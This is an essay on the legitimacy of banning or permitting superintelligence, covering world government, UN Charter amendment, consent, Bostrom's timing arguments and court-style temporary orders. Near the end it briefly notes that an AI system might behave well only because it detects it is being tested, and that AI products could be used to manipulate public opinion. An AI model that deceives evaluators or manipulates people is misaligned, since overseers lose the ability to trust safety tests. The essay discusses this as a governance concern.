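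Training a leading AI model now takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments could control it by watching a limited number of data centres. That may change if the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After ten years, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take less than 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which one chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could do in about five hours. The trend may well end sooner. But if it held, a treaty that relied on counting chips in large buildings would fail, and a ban would require watching what individuals do with their own computers. This would strengthen both Bostrom's case for a world government and most people's reasons for fearing one.

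### The case against it

Immanuel Kant gave the classic objection to world government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a single power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of sovereign states. But the despotism he feared was a universal monarchy formed by absorbing other states. Kant also thought that a world republic of free and equal citizens was the rational goal, though he did not expect one in the conditions of his time.

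Wendt replies that modern technology lets a government use force anywhere, so distance no longer weakens it in the way Kant supposed. He adds that a world state that denied some people equal standing would be unstable, because they would keep fighting for recognition. An unstable tyranny can still last for generations, though, and Bostrom thinks that better surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable.

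Nagel holds that people owe one another social and economic justice only within a state. If he is right, global inequality gives nobody a duty to found a world state, because people would owe one another that kind of justice only once the state existed. But his view doesn't weaken the argument from catastrophe, since a world government that stopped a dangerous project would be acting on the humanitarian duties that Nagel accepts.

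The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about tyranny. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits that this involves guesswork, but warns that people who turn to world government to deal with other catastrophic risks could help bring about a worse one.

Caplan's reason, given in an earlier post on Econlib (2005), is that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in them. As long as free countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. Mikhail Gorbachev, who later loosened the Soviet system, wrote that his trips to Western Europe in the 1970s had shaken his confidence in it. Under a world government, there would be no free countries outside to learn from. Caplan concludes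 that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession. A superintelligence that never aged and stayed loyal to a regime's founders would solve that problem.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that such a regime would be difficult to establish. It would first have to dominate much of the world, either by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, resistance at home, and social and political change. But a tyrant who captured a working world government would face no outside competition, because its founders would already have removed it.

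The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people could no longer escape bad policies by emigrating, and that voters, who often know little about their own country's politics, would know even less about the world's. A paper from the World Government Research Network ranks three dangers of a world government, from the most likely and least serious to the least likely and most serious: stifled diversity and competition, the loss of emigration, and global despotism.

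The objection that each vote would count for too little under a world government may be weaker than the others. India had nearly a billion registered voters at its last general election, and a world electorate would be about six times larger. Each vote would count for less, but voters in India and the United States already have almost no individual influence. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, rejects the assumption that a single government would lead to tyranny. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies inside itself so that they could learn from each other's mistakes. However, a bad singleton would have no reason to keep that arrangement.

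### Changing the Charter

The only existing legal route to anything like a world government that includes all 193 UN members is to amend the UN Charter, which *Chapter XVIII* allows members to do in two ways.

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly must first adopt an amendment by a vote of two thirds of its members, or 129 of 193. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unlike in the Assembly's ordinary votes. At least 129 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify the amendment under their own constitutions. Once they do, it binds every member. As many as 64 states could be bound against their will, but a permanent member could not.

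Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. The Assembly can call one by the same two-thirds majority if any nine members of the Security Council agree, and no permanent member can veto the decision. Each state has one vote at the conference, and a two-thirds vote is enough to recommend a change. But the change takes effect only after the ratifications Article 108 requires, so any permanent member could negotiate for years and then block it by refusing to ratify.

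The United States would also face obstacles at home. The Senate would have to approve the amendment by a two-thirds vote. A world legislature with power over Americans would probably also require amending the US Constitution, because a treaty cannot override it. Any thirteen of the fifty states can block a constitutional amendment. The thirteen least populous states together have about 15 million people, less than 0.2% of humanity, so their legislatures could in effect prevent a world government.

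Members have amended the Charter before. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified the change within two years. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, suggests that the many newly independent members changed the permanent members' calculation. He also notes that accepting more Council members is easier than giving up a privilege. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists the amendments that have taken effect, the last in 1973, and none removed the veto.

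Even changes that few governments oppose can stall. The Charter still refers to "enemy states", meaning the countries that fought the Allies in the Second World War. The Assembly called these clauses obsolete in 1995 and resolved in 2005 to delete them, according to Chakraborty's *What is ‘enemy state’ in UN Charter, which Japan wants removed*. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was still asking for their removal.

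A state might be able to leave the United Nations if the Charter were amended over its objection. The Charter's drafters recorded at San Francisco that a member could withdraw if an amendment changed its rights and duties in a way it could not accept. A state that opposed a world government could cite this statement, withdraw, and keep its AI laboratories open. The world government would then have to let it go or force it to stay.

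### The campaigns for a conference and a parliament

Article 109 also provided for a vote on a review conference after ten years. The Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026) reports an advocate's claim that 17 states accepted the Charter in 1945 only because of this provision. The article guaranteed only that the question would come up on the Assembly's agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council concurred, although the Soviet Union voted against. Governments have never agreed that the time has come.

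Campaigners are now trying to revive it. Their coalition launched in September 2025, with the former Irish president Mary Robinson as the main speaker, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*. Brazil, India and South Africa had jointly called for a conference in 2024. The Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, also called for one in June 2026, according to the coalition, Article 109 (2026). Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that Romania also backed the idea in the General Assembly. Under the timetable in Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, the Assembly would call the conference in 2027 and delegates would meet in 2030.

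Ryan argues that a conference would be worthwhile even if the permanent members ratified nothing. Delegates could adopt declarations or agree on how to read existing articles, which would embarrass governments that obstructed the majority. They might agree that building superintelligence counts as a threat to the peace, which would help the sponsor of a Security Council resolution. These measures would fall far short of a world government, and companies might build superintelligence before 2030.

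Some reformers want a parliament as well. *Las reformas de la ONU y el temor al fracaso*, an article in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, describes a plan for a citizens' assembly of at most 600 members alongside the General Assembly. Each country would have at least two seats and at most a tenth of the total. With four fifths of the votes, the two assemblies could override a Security Council veto on matters that affect the survival of the human species. The article gives genocide and war crimes as examples, but superintelligence would fit at least as well.

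The seats would represent people more equally than one vote per state does, but large differences would remain. Two seats for each of 193 countries would take 386 of the 600, leaving 214 to distribute by population. India could have at most 60, or one for every 24 million people, while Tuvalu would have one for every 5,000. The plan would also need the five permanent members to ratify the loss of their veto.

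The General Assembly could probably create a weaker parliament by itself, because Article 22 of the Charter lets it set up subsidiary bodies. This would avoid the veto, but the parliament could only advise, since the Assembly has no power to bind states and cannot pass on a power it lacks.

### The founding problem

Suppose that governments found a way around the veto. Someone would still have to decide that a world government should exist, and that decision would bind everyone. The difficulty can be set out in steps:

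1. A decision that binds everyone is legitimate only if it comes from someone with authority over everyone.
2. Nobody has that authority now, which is why people propose a world government.
3. The decision to create a world government would bind everyone.
4. Therefore nobody can now create one legitimately.

By the same reasoning, no decision on superintelligence can be legitimate until a world government exists, and under the fourth step nobody may found one.

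Defenders of the Charter route could reject the second step. Every UN member accepted Article 108 when it joined, so the states that amend the Charter have authority from the start. This settles the legal question for UN members, but the moral argument is weaker, since agreeing to let others amend an organisation of sovereign states is hardly agreeing to let them abolish that sovereignty.

A better objection is that almost no existing government could meet the standard set by the first step. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, which allowed no change unless every state agreed. They wrote a new constitution instead and declared that nine of the thirteen states could bring it into force among themselves. Rhode Island's voters rejected it by more than ten to one. The state joined in 1790, by a margin of two votes, after the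 US Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade. Few people now deny the federal government's right to govern Rhode Island. Either nearly all governments are illegitimate, or a government can acquire a right to rule that its founders lacked.

Wendt points to a similar circular problem with power. Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a state because life without one is so dangerous. This gives people a reason to obey a state that already exists, but it doesn't explain how frightened people could create one. They would need to trust the new state's soldiers and police, who would be armed and afraid of one another, with nobody yet above them. A world government would face this problem with American, Chinese and Russian soldiers, whose generals would have nuclear weapons.

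### Three ways out

The founders could ask the world's people to approve the new government in a referendum, but somebody would have to decide how to count the votes. If a majority of all voters were enough, a country could lose its independence even though most of its people had voted to keep it. Voters elsewhere would have the right to outvote them only if the world were already one political community. If each country had to approve separately, the new government would have authority only over the countries that approved it, as with an ordinary treaty.

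Many of the votes would also not show consent, because most people live under autocracies, by V-Dem's count, and an autocratic government can forbid a referendum or rig it. Even democratic governments do not always accept the result. French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the European Union in 2005, but governments put most of its contents into another treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without a second referendum.

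**Gradual acceptance.** A world government might start without a good claim to authority and earn one by governing well. Nagel thinks global justice, if it ever comes, will probably come in a similar way. Effective institutions that serve the powerful would appear first, and the people subject to them would then demand fairness and a say.

The European Union is an encouraging precedent. Six countries pooled control of their coal and steel in the early 1950s, citizens first elected the European Parliament in 1979, and the parliament later gained the power to block many laws. But the process took decades, every country chose to join, and Britain could leave in 2020. A world government created to deal with superintelligence would have to make its most important decision in its first years, when its claim to authority would be weakest. Later acceptance might prove little. The philosopher Bernard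 Williams argued that people's acceptance of a ruler does not justify the rule if the ruler's power produced that acceptance. This would be a particular worry with a government able to watch everyone and shape what they read.

**A constituent assembly.** Delegates from every country could meet to write a world constitution, as national assemblies have done for their own countries. This would involve more people in the founding than a summit of leaders would, but someone would still have to convene the assembly and decide who sat in it. In 1977 private campaigners met in Innsbruck, Austria, as a "World Constituent Assembly" and adopted a constitution for the whole Earth. Billions of people have never heard of it, and no government adopted it.

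Organisers could choose delegates by lot, which would reduce the influence of governments and parties. In 2021 a "Global Assembly" on the climate chose its 100 members this way, using locations picked at random from a population map. Such an assembly might draft a fairer text than diplomats would, but it would have no power to put it into effect. The text might never be adopted, as happened in Iceland. In 2012 two thirds of those who voted there wanted a citizens' council's draft to be the basis of a new constitution, but parliament never passed it.

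Of the three, a constituent assembly followed by separate ratification in each country comes closest to meeting the moral objection, but it would probably leave out some of the states that matter most. Gradual acceptance could eventually include them, but a person or group would first have to hold power without permission, and the others would have to trust the holder to give some of it up.

### Whether the remedy could be worse than the danger

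A world government could be more dangerous than the decision it was created to make. Comparing Caplan's 5% chance of lasting tyranny with the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts can't settle whether it would be, because Caplan's figure covers a thousand years and includes every way such a tyranny might arise. The answer depends on how much a world government would raise the chance of tyranny, how much it would lower the chance of extinction, and how bad each outcome would be.

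Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 10%. A narrow treaty would cut it to 6% and add one percentage point to the chance of a lasting tyranny. A world government would cut it to 4% and add ten points to the chance of tyranny. Compared with having neither, the world government lowers the risk of extinction by six points and raises the risk of tyranny by ten, so it is worth having if extinction is at least 1.7 times as bad as tyranny. Compared with the treaty, it lowers the risk of extinction by only two points and raises the risk of tyranny by nine, so extinction would have to be at least 4.5 times as bad. Many people would judge that it is, since a tyranny might one day fall. Others think that a thousand years of terror would be worse than extinction. Either way, a world government has to be better than the best narrower arrangement, and comparing it only with doing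 nothing makes it look better than it is.

The strongest reply is that refusing to create a world government might not prevent one. Bostrom warns that a single state or small group with superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage and become a singleton by itself. He thinks a singleton set up in advance might share the benefits more fairly. If a laboratory were about to gain such an advantage, the alternative to an elected world government might be an unelected one. But the urgent task would then be to stop the laboratory, and governments could attempt that together without a permanent world government.

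The worst combination would be a world government that used superintelligence itself. It could ban everyone else from building one while secretly building its own, and no rival government would exist to discover it. Anyone who proposes a world government to stop superintelligence therefore has to say who would inspect that government.

### A world government on the four tests

No world government exists, and a new one would get its mandate from its founders. A federation limited to superintelligence would have a clearer mandate than the Security Council has. A fully sovereign world state could also decide the limits of its own powers, and anyone who objected could appeal only to that state's own judges.

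An elected world government could represent people more equally than any existing body, because a vote in India would count as much as a vote in Tuvalu. But people everywhere would have to be able to vote freely. If autocratic governments chose their countries' members, government officials would speak for most of humanity, much as they do in the General Assembly.

A working world state would be better able to secure compliance than any other body, since the power to compel is part of what makes it a state. Until it was working, it would have only as much power over the United States and China as those two gave it. A federation that relied on their armies would be in much the same position as the Security Council.

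Voters might be able to dismiss a world government, whereas no one can dismiss a permanent member of the Security Council. Courts and a free press could also restrain a world government if it allowed them to. But Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy depends on independent outsiders who can check what an institution publishes, and everyone able to check a world government would also be living under it.

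## Whether forbidding, permitting and postponing need the same authority

A body with no right to permit superintelligence might still have the right to forbid it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any one passenger is entitled to refuse, and the driver may go ahead only if all of them agree.

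Many opponents of superintelligence argue, in broadly similar terms, that building it would expose everyone to a grave and possibly irreversible risk. On this view, nobody may expose people to such a risk without their agreement or that of a body entitled to speak for them. No such body exists, so nobody can now permit superintelligence. A body with a weaker claim to speak for the world may still forbid it, because forbidding it exposes people to nothing comparable.

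### Who has to accept the risk

Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that governments that let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are failing in their duty.

Some risks don't need permission. Drivers endanger strangers every day without asking them, and Häggström accepts that some chance of catastrophe is too small to matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Anyone who gave permission would have to consider the combined risk of all the projects they had allowed.

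Governments have taken a risk of this kind before without asking the people exposed to it. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the army went ahead with the test in July 1945. The physicists were right, but that does not show that the project was entitled to decide for everybody else.

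Agreement among eight billion people is harder to define. If each person could veto superintelligence, nobody would build it. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a right to opt out is not informed consent. Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". In the more recent *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

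An individual veto would also block a ban, since somebody would always object to it. Requiring everyone's agreement favours whatever happens when people fail to agree. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show that not building superintelligence is the right default.

Those who think forbidding needs less authority than permitting can argue that a government has the standing to forbid superintelligence in its own territory, but not to accept the danger on behalf of foreigners. A ban would restrain only the few companies able to build superintelligence. If the United States, China and the few other countries that could host a laboratory capable of building it each banned it, the result would be close to a worldwide ban, without any international body.

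### What a ban takes away

A ban also harms people who never agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure most of what kills them.

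His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

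Bostrom's calculations count only people now alive, which leaves out the loss of all future generations, and he says that they do not by themselves support any policy. They also do not support building immediately regardless of the danger, because delay is often better when the risk falls as researchers learn more. On his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is a little over nine years away. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. His case is much stronger against a ban lasting generations than against one lasting a few years.

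The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will commits a crime, even if the operation would probably have saved her. As Häggström complains, Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström also doubts that most people would accept anything like a 20% chance of dying soon in return for a thousand years of life. Surgical patients can also each decide for themselves, whereas everyone would have to face the risk from superintelligence together.

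Bostrom's objection still weakens the claim that a ban needs little authority. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young, well-off people can be more patient. Whoever imposes a ban is therefore choosing between groups with opposed interests. Humanity may be able to reverse the ban later, but that would not help someone who died while it was in force, such as an 80-year-old with heart disease.

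Someone who favours a ban can reply that failing to save people is different from killing them. People have a right not to be killed by a company in San Francisco, but no right to have it invent a cure for them. Most people accept some distinction of this kind. It becomes harder to rely on when a government stops a company from trying to produce the cure, because the government is then interfering, not just declining to help.

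### Whether the status quo is neutral

The law already permits building superintelligence by default. If no body is entitled to decide, the laboratories continue, so the lack of an authority helps the people who did not ask for permission. The asymmetry argument shows at most that they have no right to build it, which does not stop them.

A world without superintelligence would not be safe either. People would still face pandemics and nuclear war, and a superintelligence might reduce those dangers. Someone making the argument can accept this and still say that a company needs a special justification for adding a new danger to serious existing ones, much as a doctor needs consent to give an experimental drug to someone who is already ill.

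That would settle who bears the burden of proof, but not how much proof a company would need, which depends partly on how dangerous the world is without the company's product.

### Whether a ban needs more coercion

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has objected that enforcing a ban would be worse than what the ban prevents. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post that disagrees with him, he fears a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Bostrom lists a similar danger, that governments would build a strong apparatus of control to enforce a pause and the world would become more totalitarian. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, uses the term "response risk" for the general problem that a proposed remedy may do more harm than good, and recommends making judgements about such risks more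 democratic.

As the objection shows, a more dangerous decision does not necessarily need more coercion. Plain permission needs no inspectors. A ban needs inspectors and penalties, and so does permission on conditions, because licensing has no effect if companies can work without a licence. If authority were needed only to justify coercion, plain permission would need the least of the three.

A body making this decision may therefore need the right to accept a danger on other people's behalf if it permits superintelligence, and a different right, to compel those who want to build it, if it forbids it. Governments already have the second right within their own borders. One person in the debate over Ball's objection pointed out that governments routinely ban technologies without any central world power. Dozens of countries, for example, forbid cloning babies, each under its own law. But a country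 gains no military advantage by cloning babies, so its neighbours do not need to check whether it is doing so.

The ban would need much more authority if its supporters used force against states that had not accepted it, or if computers became so efficient that inspectors had to watch what people did at home. Its supporters could then no longer say that it binds only a few companies, because it would restrain almost everyone.

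### Temporary orders

Courts face a similar choice when they do not yet know who is right. A judge may order a developer not to demolish a historic house until the trial, because a demolished house cannot be brought back. In a 1986 case the American judge Richard Posner reduced the reasoning to a formula. The court should grant the order if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the probability that the person asking for the order is in the right, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm that person would suffer without it, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

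Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence, if built now, would kill everyone. The expected loss is then 10% of eight billion lives, or 800 million. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, even on the absurdly generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths the day someone switched it on. Multiplying by the 90% chance that it would be safe gives 56 million, so the order to delay passes the test easily.

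However, a judge's order lasts until a trial settles the matter, while a year's pause might end with the danger unchanged. People would then have died because of the delay, and it would have saved no one. On the same generous assumption, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. That would depend on what researchers learned during the year. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest once they have a nearly finished system to study, so he thinks a short pause then would do more good than a longer one now. But the later pause would leave less room for error, since someone would have to recognise in time that the system had reached that stage.

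Courts can also issue such orders on weak authority. The International Court of Justice may do so before establishing that it can hear the case. It asks whether it appears to have jurisdiction, whether the claimed rights are plausible, and whether irreparable harm might happen before it can rule. In July 1951 it ordered Iran and Britain not to disrupt the operations of a British oil company that Iran had nationalised. A year later it decided that it had no jurisdiction, and the order lapsed.

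By analogy, a body with a doubtful claim to decide on superintelligence might still be justified in halting the most dangerous work for some months. It would have to show that the danger was near and choose the mildest measure that would keep the choice open. As an example of a limited measure, Bostrom describes the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

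A halt should be shorter when the authority behind it is weaker. American federal courts can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once, for another 14, unless the other side agrees to a longer extension. An order made after both sides have argued can last until the trial. A halt declared by a few governments in an emergency should similarly expire quickly unless a wider group, including states that opposed it, has had a chance to debate it.

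The analogy has two limits. First, interim orders work poorly against a state that denies the court's authority. In 1973 the same Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case was pending. France said that the Court had no jurisdiction and carried on testing. Second, a court can justify a temporary order because it will later give a final ruling, and no institution is due to give one on superintelligence. For a pause to be truly temporary, it would have to include work on creating a body that could give that ruling, with a date by which governments must report progress.

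### Temporary orders that never end

The International Whaling Commission meant its 1982 moratorium to be a pause and promised to reconsider it by 1990. Its scientists then devised a method for calculating how many whales people could kill without endangering the stocks, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. The Commission has never used the method to set commercial catch limits, because that takes three quarters of the votes and many members now oppose whaling altogether. Japan left in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. The members that oppose whaling may be right to protect whales for their own sake, but a measure that states adopted to protect stocks became a nearly permanent prohibition without a vote on whether it should be one.

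Bostrom suggests how repeated postponement of superintelligence could become permanent. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute and never go in. A body with power over the launch date could do the same, especially if its members were always people who had little to lose by waiting. When the postponed date came, a new generation of officials would have their own reasons for delay. He thinks that competition would normally prevent this, but that an international body with wide discretion over timing might not face any.

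Delay could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Chips would keep improving during a ban on training unless it also covered chip development, so companies might make a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the ban ended.

Some pauses do end. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. The group had no legal power, but scientists complied. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers replaced the pause with safety rules. They wanted to return to the work and knew what they had to agree on first. Each renewal of a pause on superintelligence should be harder than the last, for example by requiring a larger majority, so that officials cannot extend it merely because that is easier than deciding.

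The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the term "long reflection" for a period, perhaps a very long one, in which humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Such a pause would require an authority that could prevent every state and company, for generations, from acting on its own answer, and that had a right to be obeyed by people born after the pause began.

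### Who could certify the Statement's conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg reported on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, is the best-known proposal for a ban with conditions for ending it. The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). But the text would forbid all development of superintelligence until both conditions were met, and it does not say who would judge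 whether they had been.

Ball objected to the conditions more than to the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he did not see how research could continue under a ban "until proven safe". His worry has some merit. If researchers can learn whether a system is safe mainly by working on something close to it, a complete ban might prevent them from collecting the evidence needed to lift the ban. A licensed project under international supervision could avoid this, but whoever licensed it would already be allowing part of what the Statement forbids.

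The UN's scientific panel is the obvious candidate to judge the scientific condition. It has shown some willingness to give unwelcome news, warning in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Its terms forbid it to prescribe policy, but it could probably report whether researchers agree about safety, since that describes opinion. If a treaty made the end of the ban depend on that report, the panel's 40 members would in effect be granting permission, and governments would fight over who they were. The United States has already voted against the present members.

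Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee that their systems are safe. National regulators would judge whether the systems are safe, and could at least order a company to open its records. But if the American regulator were satisfied and the Kenyan one were not, Kenyans would bear the risk anyway.

Whoever judged would have to choose which scientists to believe, as an inspecting agency's staff would, and decide how many of them make a consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work in 1988 and, even with temperature records to examine, did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021. Tests of an AI system may be less reliable than those records. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers everything a system will meet in use, and that a capable system might behave well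 only because it detects a test. Trusting the results would require knowing that the system does not deceive, which is much of what the tests are supposed to establish.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a related objection from a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something "that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". The paper answers that people could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not help a panel that has to certify the danger is gone, which would need to know what it was certifying.

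Experts can also agree and be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Experts who agreed that superintelligence was safe would have less experience to rely on than those physicists had, so the judges should probably ask for a margin of safety as well as agreement.

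Public buy-in is easier to measure but harder to define. The institute published an American poll with the Statement, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race, but that figure counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, presumably including people with no opinion. The poll is fair evidence that Americans want caution, though it comes from a campaigning organisation. It did not cover the other 96% of humanity, and if public support is required because everyone would bear the risk, American support cannot be enough.

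Häggström would look for the answer in elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. No country has held such an election. International surveys could reach people in countries without free elections, although some would be afraid to answer honestly. But an opinion given to a pollster in five minutes is weak evidence that someone has accepted a risk of death. Companies could also spend heavily to change people's opinions, and might use their own AI products to do it. OpenAI's first framework for testing its models listed persuasion among four dangerous abilities, and the systems closest to superintelligence would presumably be the most persuasive.

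A slower method, asking a board of residents to study the question, has worked on a small scale. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard to hold off on some gene-splicing research for three months, then extended the halt. It appointed a board of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones. The council adopted the recommendations in early 1977. Boards like this in many countries could show whether people who had studied the question would accept superintelligence. But the people who lived near the laboratories had elected Cambridge's council, so it had the right to act on the board's answer. With boards in many countries, somebody would have to decide how many must agree, and whether a refusal in India outweighed approval in the United States. Whoever decided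 that would need nearly as much authority as a body entitled to permit superintelligence outright.
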